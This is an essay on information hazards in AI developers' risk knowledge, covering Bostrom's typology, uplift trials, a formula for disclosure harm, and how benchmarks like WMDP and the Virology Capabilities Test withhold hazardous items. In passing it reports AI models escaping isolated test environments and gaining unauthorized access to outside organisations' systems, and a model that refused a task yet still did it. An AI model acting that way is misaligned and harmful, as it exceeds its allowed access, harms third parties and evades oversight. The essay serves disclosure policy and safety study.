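# Information hazards in what AI developers know about risk: which findings help attackers and which only embarrass the firm

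## Bostrom's typology and the kinds of risk knowledge AI developers hold

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such hazards into types, with examples from weapons research, markets, politics and family life. Companies that build large AI models test them before release to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they keep records of what goes wrong. Some of what they learn could help an attacker. Other findings would hurt only the company, which could lose customers, investors or goodwill. Since a company can claim that publishing either kind is dangerous, outsiders need a way to tell them apart.

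Bostrom's definition covers only true information. He leaves out falsehoods, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because the ways they do harm are often obvious. A developer's false announcement that its model is harmless is therefore not an information hazard, even if it does a great deal of damage.

Information can be hazardous if it poses a risk of harm; nobody has to show that harm occurred or will occur. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a clarification of the concept, notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The group prefers "potential information hazard" when people have no specific reason to expect harm and only want to keep the possibility in mind, and it advises against applying the label to all biological research. It also corrects the common misuse of the term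 for knowledge that hurts only the person who learns it, such as a film spoiler. In AI, the most important information hazards harm other people.

Whether information is a hazard also depends on whose point of view one takes. Information that leads the police to a criminal harms the criminal. Bostrom does not count this as a risk if the harm is right, but it is still an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. Similarly, publishing a lapse recorded in a company's files may be a hazard to the company but benefit everyone else.

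### Six modes of transfer

Bostrom's first scheme sorts hazards by mode of transfer, the form in which information passes from one party to another. The simplest type is the data hazard, a risk from specific details. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.

An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without such details. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and can work out the rest. Sometimes the idea is only that something can be done. Once one country has demonstrated a nuclear bomb, others know that it is possible and become more likely to try to build one.

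An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to a few potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom imagines a society that concentrates its defensive planning on viral attacks, from which an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The more accurately defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Trying to conceal information can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, for example, a rather dull book by Bostrom's account, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

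In a template hazard, the information that spreads is a pattern others can imitate, such as a process, an organisational structure or a role model. If a firm's advantage comes from how it organises its work, a competitor can copy that without obtaining any documents. People also pick up habits from bad company, often without noticing.

A signaling hazard arises when a statement or action reveals, apart from its content, some hidden quality of whoever makes it. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, because working on it would make them look unsound and could unfairly damage their reputations. Society then risks leaving an important subject to less able people.

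The last mode is evocation, in which a vivid description can trigger mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not. This matters for horrifying or tempting material, but much less for test scores and technical findings, which developers mostly report plainly.

### Who bears the harm

Bostrom also sorts the same hazards by their effect. This second scheme has more than two dozen types, including damage to markets, social norms and people's peace of mind. Six are relevant to what AI developers know.

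| Type of hazard | What goes wrong | Example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | An enemy, or someone who may become one, learns something and grows more dangerous | A burglar finds out where a household keeps its money and when the family will return |
| Competitiveness | A competitor gains from information, perhaps without wishing anyone harm | A better-informed applicant wins the job |
| Intellectual property | Another firm gets hold of a firm's protected know-how | A rival takes a product apart or hires away the staff |
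| Knowing-too-much | Possession of information makes the holder a target | Two doctors refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife; a court later condemned them to death |
| Recognition | A public statement ends a pretence that depended on silence | Two gentlemen both ignore the fact that one of them has broken wind |
| Embarrassment | Facts about a party come out and cause it distress or loss of reputation | The Soviet launch of Sputnik 1 undercut the American claim to technological superiority |

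With enemy hazards, the defender's own work often produces the dangerous information. In Bostrom's example of military research, a country develops a new weapon, its enemy steals or copies the design, and in the next war "we battle our own inventions". Safety testing is closely analogous, because an AI developer that searches for the most harmful thing its model can do produces knowledge that may not have existed before.

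Bostrom does not treat embarrassment as trivial, though it looks like the least serious entry in the table. Reputation makes up a large part of the value of many firms, and damage to it can cost billions of dollars. He classes the hazard as a mixture because it commonly combines psychological distress with a loss of competitive position, and it often takes the form of a signaling hazard. It can also make people less frank. He cites a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee that found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. Trying to avoid embarrassment can also hurt people outside the institution. In his account, leaders prolonged the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan because they were reluctant to suffer the damage to their reputation from admitting defeat.

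Both schemes are needed, because the mode describes how information travels and the effect identifies who gets hurt. For example, if a file of exact technical data contains only a cheaper way to train a chatbot, a leak would mainly hurt the firm that owns it. The file is a data hazard by mode and an intellectual property hazard by effect, but it may provide no misuse uplift. Misuse uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing serious harm, compared with their chance without the help.

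One event can also fall under several headings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The technical details of the vulnerability are a data hazard, and also an enemy hazard as long as other people's software still contains the flaw. The mere fact that models can do this is an idea hazard. The fact that it happened during OpenAI's own testing is a signaling hazard, because it reflects on the company's care and embarrasses it. These pieces of information call for different treatment, which a single decision to publish or withhold the whole incident would not allow. How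 much each piece would help an attacker is a separate question of degree.

### What developers know about their own models

Much of what the public learns about these matters comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are versions of a single model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together and appear on their own schedule. Other developers issue similar documents, such as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which has sections on biological and chemical tests, cybersecurity,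 AI self-improvement and safeguards.

The most visible risk knowledge that developers hold is evaluation scores. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with, or carry out, seriously harmful tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. Developers also know the flaws of their tests. Anthropic, for example, plans to retire one of its biology evaluations because it increasingly doubts that a good score predicts success in a laboratory.

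Developers use scores to help decide whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of ability they defined in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the specialists whose scarcity now holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, but conceded that nobody can be fully confident where the line falls. It placed the model below CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic made the same two decisions about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks later.

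Every score is based on test items and transcripts. Test items are the questions or tasks, with their answers and grading rules, and transcripts record step by step what the model wrote and did. Red teaming, in which specialists act as attackers, produces more material of this sort. Experts in biological and chemical defence worked with Mythos 5.1 to develop scenarios of catastrophic attack, then rated each scenario from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, which on Anthropic's scale means that the model saves an expert meaningful time. One of three chemists rated uplift at 0. Anthropic published the ratings and the scale but not the scenarios, so readers can see how worried the experts were without learning what they devised.

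A low score may only mean that the testers did not know how to use the model, or that the model declined to answer. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for example through prompting, tools or further training. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed, for much of its biology testing, and gave participants web search and research tools. In another exercise, on a defensive problem in crop disease, it paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic's own science fellows, who took part in the red teaming, reported that they still needed their expertise to phrase questions in a way that brought out useful answers. A developer that has learned to elicit a model's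 abilities well therefore has knowledge that is not contained in its test scores.

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them. The definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 are short threat models. CB-1 involves a person with modest training and a known weapon, and CB-2 involves a well-funded team that cannot recruit a world-class specialist. Anthropic looks at long sequences of tasks rather than single questions and answers because the processes involved are prone to failure and have many bottlenecks. A fuller threat model has to judge which bottlenecks matter most, and that judgment is useful to both attackers and defenders. Some threat models don't involve a human attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long chapter on AI systems that might act against their developers' intentions, including a section on specific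 pathways to harm.

Developers also know the weaknesses of their safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), limits on who may use a model, and rewards for people who report flaws. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic summarized testing by its own staff and outsiders in one sentence, which said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Some weaknesses arise because nobody switched a safeguard on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported such a case from the August risk report, in which the gap lasted eleven months.

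Incident records describe what has gone wrong in testing or in use. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The kinds of knowledge can therefore overlap, since these test records also became incident records once Anthropic reviewed them. Incidents can also change a developer's overall risk assessment. In the September card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that followed the recent disclosures.

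### What stays private, and Bostrom's caveats

Published documents contain only part of what AI developers know about risk. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the section of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and on extensive other data that Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

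This kind of arrangement allows for an attestation, in which an outside party that has seen withheld material vouches for what the public report says about it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Critics without such access have to argue from the published text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the November system card for Anthropic's next model and titled the part on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A threshold decision can thus damage a developer's credibility even when it contains nothing a weapon-maker could use.

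Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm, but he does not estimate how common or serious those harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information, so his typology does not settle who should see what. In many cases, he thinks, "the best response is no response". The benefits may be so large that society still invests too little in discovering and spreading information, and ignorance has its own dangers. Where some response is necessary, there are alternatives to secrecy. People can put less effort into discovering a certain kind of fact, or choose a safer format and context for it. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to release more.

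Bostrom is also wary of the people who ask for secrecy. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and he quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz on the culture of classified work, where access to deeper secrets brings status and insiders learn to use it for their own advancement. Outsiders therefore often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. The warning applies to AI developers because the company that chooses what to redact for public safety is usually the same company that an awkward finding would embarrass.

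Bostrom expects that future science may produce information that could, if misused, contribute to an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether society should restrict some research or uphold free inquiry in every case. He suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of openness is itself an information hazard, because norms of truthful reporting are fragile and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may weaken them.

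## How to estimate the misuse uplift that a disclosure adds

Disclosure uplift is the misuse uplift someone gains by reading a published finding about an AI model. It is easy to confuse with model uplift, which comes from using the model itself. To measure disclosure uplift, one would give all participants the model and everything already public, show the finding to only some of them, and compare the two groups.

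A chatbot could help a novice a great deal even if publishing its test scores helps nobody, since the novice gets the same answers with or without knowing the scores. Conversely, a disclosure can help attackers a great deal even when the model seems weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then built better tools around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Since the model was the same, the whole gain came from knowing how to use it.

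### What the uplift trials measured

Nearly all the experimental evidence concerns model uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. Their five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

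The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction in success and a large increase. On the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

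The trial therefore did not show that AI is useless to novices. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

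*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, suggests that the models' frequent wrong advice held some participants back. It looked at a planning step that participants could complete entirely on a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them, about 21%, went on to succeed. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%. Models in 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might find more uplift.

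Effects on computer-based work were already much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

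Writing a laboratory protocol falls between the two. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of the same kind, which compared novices using the developer's new model, Beam, with novices using an existing rival, Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison is still useful because it is designed to show what a new model adds to the models people already have.

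*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND, in which 157 participants were set three simulated attacks. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going.

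### The missing measurement

All of these trials varied people's access to a model, but none varied whether participants had read a system card, a list of safeguard failures or any other finding about the model's dangers. No published trial appears to have measured the uplift from such disclosures.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, everyone who attempted one of the tasks, with or without AI, received the scientific paper that described the underlying method. The researchers thought this probably narrowed the gap between the two groups, because everyone began with the key resource. If they are right, a publication can supply part of what a model would otherwise provide. But since nobody attempted the task without the paper, we cannot tell from the study how much.

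The nearest direct test is AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), which examined whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biology models from limited public information. Some developers publish only part of how these models work, to protect their commercial value or to limit misuse. The study addresses what a description reveals, but a rebuilt tool is still several steps short of any harm, and a description of a tool's design differs from a finding about its dangers.

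Decisions about publication therefore still rest on judgement. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the ethical risks of publishing the trial by Hong and colleagues, then authorised publication. To measure disclosure uplift, experimenters could give every participant the same model and give a randomly chosen half the finding as well. They would then be handing out the material whose danger they wanted to measure, so they would probably have to use a harmless stand-in.

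### A formula for added harm

Without a direct measurement, a simple formula can at least set out what needs estimating:

**Added harm = (N × Δp × H) − D**

- N is the number of willing actors, meaning people or groups who would attempt the harm over some period, such as a year, and whom the finding would reach.
- Δp is the change in each actor's chance of success that results from publication. This is disclosure uplift.
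- H is the average harm if an actor succeeds, in lives, money or some other unit.
- D is the harm that defenders prevent over the same period because publication informed them, in the same unit as H.

A positive result means that publication adds harm, and a negative one means that it reduces harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people would attempt a certain attack in a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success. A developer publishes a finding that raises the chance to 1%. Δp is then 0.005, which means one additional successful attack (200 × 0.005). If each success does $10 million of damage and defenders use the finding to prevent $4 million, publication adds $6 million of harm. If they prevent $12 million instead, publication reduces harm by $2 million. Now suppose the finding is only an embarrassing admission that the developer skipped a test, and the chance of success stays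 at 0.5%. Δp is then zero, so the first term is also zero, regardless of how many attackers there are or how much damage they could do.

The formula leaves out the company's own losses, because they are not misuse.

Publication might also change N, for example by encouraging people who would not otherwise have tried. The onboarding effect in the cyber trial suggests that early help can keep beginners going, although that help came from a model, not a publication. If N changes, one would compare the expected number of successes before and after publication instead of multiplying a fixed N by Δp. Actors also differ in skill, so it is better to calculate the uplift separately for each skill group than to use one average.

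A successful attack also takes more than laboratory skill. A forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* allows for this. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the novice trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

Finally, when H is enormous, as with a pandemic, even a tiny Δp can dominate the result, and nobody can estimate a tiny Δp well. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that such uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. Information that clarifies the size of a hazard is therefore very valuable, the paper adds. Safety evaluations often produce such information.

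### Search, details and execution

Δp is easier to judge if we split the effort of an attack into three parts. The attacker must find a promising route among many poor ones (search). They must also get the specifics that the route requires (details), such as a sequence, a design or the exact location of a flaw. Finally, they must carry out the attack (execution), which includes getting materials, doing the practical work and recovering from mistakes. Bostrom's modes of transfer reduce different parts of this effort.

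| Mode of transfer | Part of the cost it mainly lowers | How |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Details, and execution if the data includes a working program | The attacker no longer has to work out the specifics |
| Idea | Search | Proof that a route works makes it worth pursuing |
| Attention | Search | Someone has already picked out the best options |
| Template | Execution | The attacker copies a tested process and avoids some trial and error |
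| Signaling | Usually none, but sometimes search | A statement or silence may show where defences are thin |
| Evocation | None | It may make more people willing to try |

An attacker has to complete all three parts, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each part, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. In the invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the route, a 50% chance of getting the details right and a 2% chance of carrying the attack out. The product is the original 0.5%. If a publication supplies all the details, the second chance becomes 100% and the total rises to 1%.

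If execution instead succeeds 80% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, the same publication raises the total chance of success from 20% to 40%, and 200 actors achieve 40 more successes instead of one. The chance of success doubles in both cases, so "twofold uplift" would describe them equally well. Trials usually report ratios like this, but the formula needs the absolute difference.

Lewis and colleagues similarly compare the information an attacker needs to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous because they save the attacker the most work. The hardest piece may be practical skill rather than an experimental result.

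### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and that text conveys poorly. In a biology laboratory, it includes keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which scientific papers seldom describe. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can demonstrate a technique. Tacit knowledge is the main reason to think that most of the difficulty of a biological attack is in carrying it out, and that a leaked document would help a novice less than its contents suggest.

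The barrier may be lower than many people assume. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of it. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence. The novice trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But only about one person in 17 across both groups completed the whole core sequence, even in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials on hand. Execution still seems to account for most of the difficulty for novices, though less of it than before, and AI assistance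 may reduce its share further.

Software differs from biology because a program can carry out the steps itself. Once an expert has written a reliable exploit, a beginner may be able to run it without understanding it, and can copy it for free. Publishing the details can therefore remove most of the difficulty of carrying out an attack too. Some cyberattacks remain hard even so. The participants who failed the harder attacks in the RAND trial had to link many steps together, and no single file would have done that for them. But when a finding includes working code, it largely lacks the protection that many biological findings have, which is that attackers are unlikely to carry out the steps successfully.

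### When publication helps the defender more

The other half of the formula concerns defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps people prevent misuse more than it helps people commit it. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison held for AI.

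On the attacker's side, Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, the possibility that attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. They reject an argument researchers often make for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasoned that way, no group would ever hold back. They suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

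The other attacker factor is the ability to absorb and apply a publication's contents. This depends on whether attackers will read and understand it, what else they need, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. The design of a detection system, for example, can help someone evade detection. Publication most helps actors in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on the form of the disclosure. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled actors who had narrowly failed to discover it, while finished code helps people with much less skill.

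Defenders may also know the information already, or be unable to use it. Even if it is new and usable, publication helps them only if more people start working on a solution, an effective solution exists, and it can spread at a reasonable cost. Software flaws tend to meet all three conditions, since a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Publishing nuclear weapons research helps defenders even less, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

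Shevlane and Dafoe considered publication less favourable to security in AI research than in software. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch the way a vendor patches software. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion is only one input to a decision about publishing, because it leaves out benefits outside security, such as scientific progress or the ability of outsiders to hold laboratories to account.

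Lewis and colleagues also consider who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers probably have it already. If they are many and unskilled, publicising even an easily discovered fact can be risky, since many of them would never have found it. Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before the research begins, estimating how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. On anticipating hazards, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in biological safeguards to take as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard, because a practical demonstration may be more hazardous than a theory.

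Two case studies from biology show how difficult it is to weigh the risks and benefits of disclosure. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised the possibility of a similar change to smallpox. Some experts thought the paper should never have appeared, while others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. In 2013 another group found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence. Secrecy delayed the discovery that the danger had been overestimated, because the claims about the sequence and the antitoxins were contradicted only when other laboratories later obtained the bacteria.

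### How well these factors fit AI findings

Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind research that produces AI systems, such as methods, code and trained models. Findings about a model's dangers differ in ways that change the case for publishing, sometimes by strengthening it.

Counterfactual possession, or whether attackers would have the information anyway, also applies well here. Anyone with access to a model can get a rough idea of its abilities by asking it questions, so attackers often learn little from a published score that they could not find out themselves. The argument is weaker for results from versions that only the developer has, such as the "helpful-only" model that Anthropic used in its biology tests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testing for misuse works only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A good evaluation team will therefore know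 things that attackers do not, and the better its work, the less a developer can claim that attackers would have found out anyway.

The defender's side needs more adjustment. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all users at once, so a weakness in such a model is more like a software vulnerability than Shevlane and Dafoe's general conclusion suggests. If people can download the model, the developer can't recall the copies, and the comparison with master keys fits better. If the finding concerns something outside the model, such as a gap in how suppliers screen DNA orders, fixing it may depend on many separate organisations.

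The developer usually has the finding before anyone else, so publication does little to help it repair its own model. The benefits go to other developers with similar weaknesses, to governments, and to researchers who can check whether the finding is right. The developer could reach many of them privately, which would preserve much of D while keeping Δp small. Private sharing works less well when nobody knows in advance who could help, or when outsiders need to verify a claim, as in the botulinum case.

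The hazard from AI findings can also change faster than the hazard from the biological findings Lewis and colleagues studied, although they too advise considering both present and future hazard. A weakness in a retired model may soon be worthless to an attacker. A description of a task that current models narrowly fail may become more useful once a better model can do the part they fail at. The errors Rodriguez and colleagues found in mid-2025 models had mostly disappeared a year later, so an estimate of Δp based on those models would already be out of date.

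## Data hazards: test items, transcripts and specific weaknesses

To test whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, testers need questions that few people can answer, and an expert has to write down the correct answers. If the model does well, its transcripts will also contain correct answers, often with explanations. A test of hacking ability may produce a working attack on software that people still use. These materials are data hazards because they contain specific details that an attacker could follow as instructions. Some of those details may never have been written down before the test.

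Most of the information surrounding test items, transcripts and specific weaknesses is harmless. Knowing that a test has 300 questions, and that graders give no credit for incomplete answers, doesn't help anyone grow a virus.

| Material | Parts that could serve as instructions | Parts that give an attacker little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Expert answers, detailed marking criteria, questions whose wording gives away a method | Number of items, question format, grading method, scores |
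| Transcripts | Correct answers, working plans or code, useful passages in replies that begin with a refusal | Success and refusal rates, length of the run, general types of mistake |
| Weaknesses | Exploit code, the exact location of the flaw and, before a fix, sometimes even the name of the affected product | Number and severity of flaws, dates of discovery and repair |

In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published a report that doesn't give away the answers. The report describes the format of each test, how graders marked it, what the model scored and how often it refused. One test has 96 open-ended questions, which graders mark against lists of things an answer must and must not contain. Readers can judge the test from that description, but publishing the lists would reveal most of the answers. When SecureBio quotes the model's reply to a protein-design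 task, it replaces the goal and the recommended tools with general descriptions in brackets.

The quoted reply was a refusal. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, suggested a safer alternative and then did work that met the criteria for the original task. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still scored points. A developer that released all transcripts containing refusals as harmless would therefore release some usable answers. Someone has to read the transcripts before release.

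Keeping test items private also protects the test itself. Developers train models on text from the internet, so published questions and answers can end up in the training data, and a model may then score well from memory. That spoils the test but doesn't help attackers. A developer that withholds test items should say whether it is trying to prevent misuse or protect the test, because the second reason can justify withholding harmless questions.

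### Filtering the questions: WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, was an early public test of hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that developers' private tests prevented other researchers from studying how to measure and reduce misuse. They also wanted a public way to measure unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

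They solved this by asking about knowledge close to the hazard. They distinguished three kinds of knowledge: general knowledge, such as textbook biology; expert knowledge that could lead towards a weapon; and instructions for making one. The questions cover the expert knowledge. Some concern research that comes before a dangerous step, and others concern a neighbouring topic or one component of an attack. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one that scores well may still be unable to put the pieces together.

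The team then immediately dropped any questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. The team also worked with outside lawyers to assess whether publication would comply with US export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions and left 1,520. Li and colleagues kept the removed questions private and used them to check whether the milder questions were an adequate substitute. Two open models had similar accuracy on both sets, before and after unlearning. Two models are weak evidence, but the result suggests that outsiders can learn from the public questions roughly what they would learn from the hazardous ones. The team was also careful with transcripts. In an appendix, they report that an automated attack got one model to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, but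 the printed reply stops after a general opening sentence.

The questions are still public, and the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face lists about 3,670 of them. According to project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, a software index, the team cut some cybersecurity questions because they were too long and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The total therefore does not seem to have fallen because questions were too hazardous.

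The biology papers that researchers use to test unlearning have had tighter controls. SecureBio, which helped develop WMDP, has asked applicants to give their name, institutions and a list of collaborators on a request form, and has forbidden them to share the collection. The papers come from the scientific literature, so these controls protect only the selection, which could save an attacker a long search.

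### Restricting the questions: the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio chose tighter control for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), introduced in 2025. The test measures whether a model can help when a virology experiment goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The final test has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio also left out a small amount of virology that it judged "excessively hazardous".

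The virology test in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is apparently the VCT, since the experts' average score is the same in both accounts. SecureBio gave each expert questions in their specialities.

SecureBio said in an information sheet for experts writing questions for a test of this kind that the test would not be open access. It reserved the right to publish nothing, publish part of the test, or grant access on conditions that depended on the request. It planned to keep the underlying data from AI developers and told the experts not to draft questions with language models, partly to keep the material out of training data.

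The VCT has become a standard test despite restricted access. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common publicly described biology benchmarks. SecureBio still runs it, and in April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, beating every expert who had taken the test. Reflection used the text-only questions to test Beam. Outsiders can therefore compare models from several developers without seeing the answers, but they have to trust SecureBio that the answers are right.

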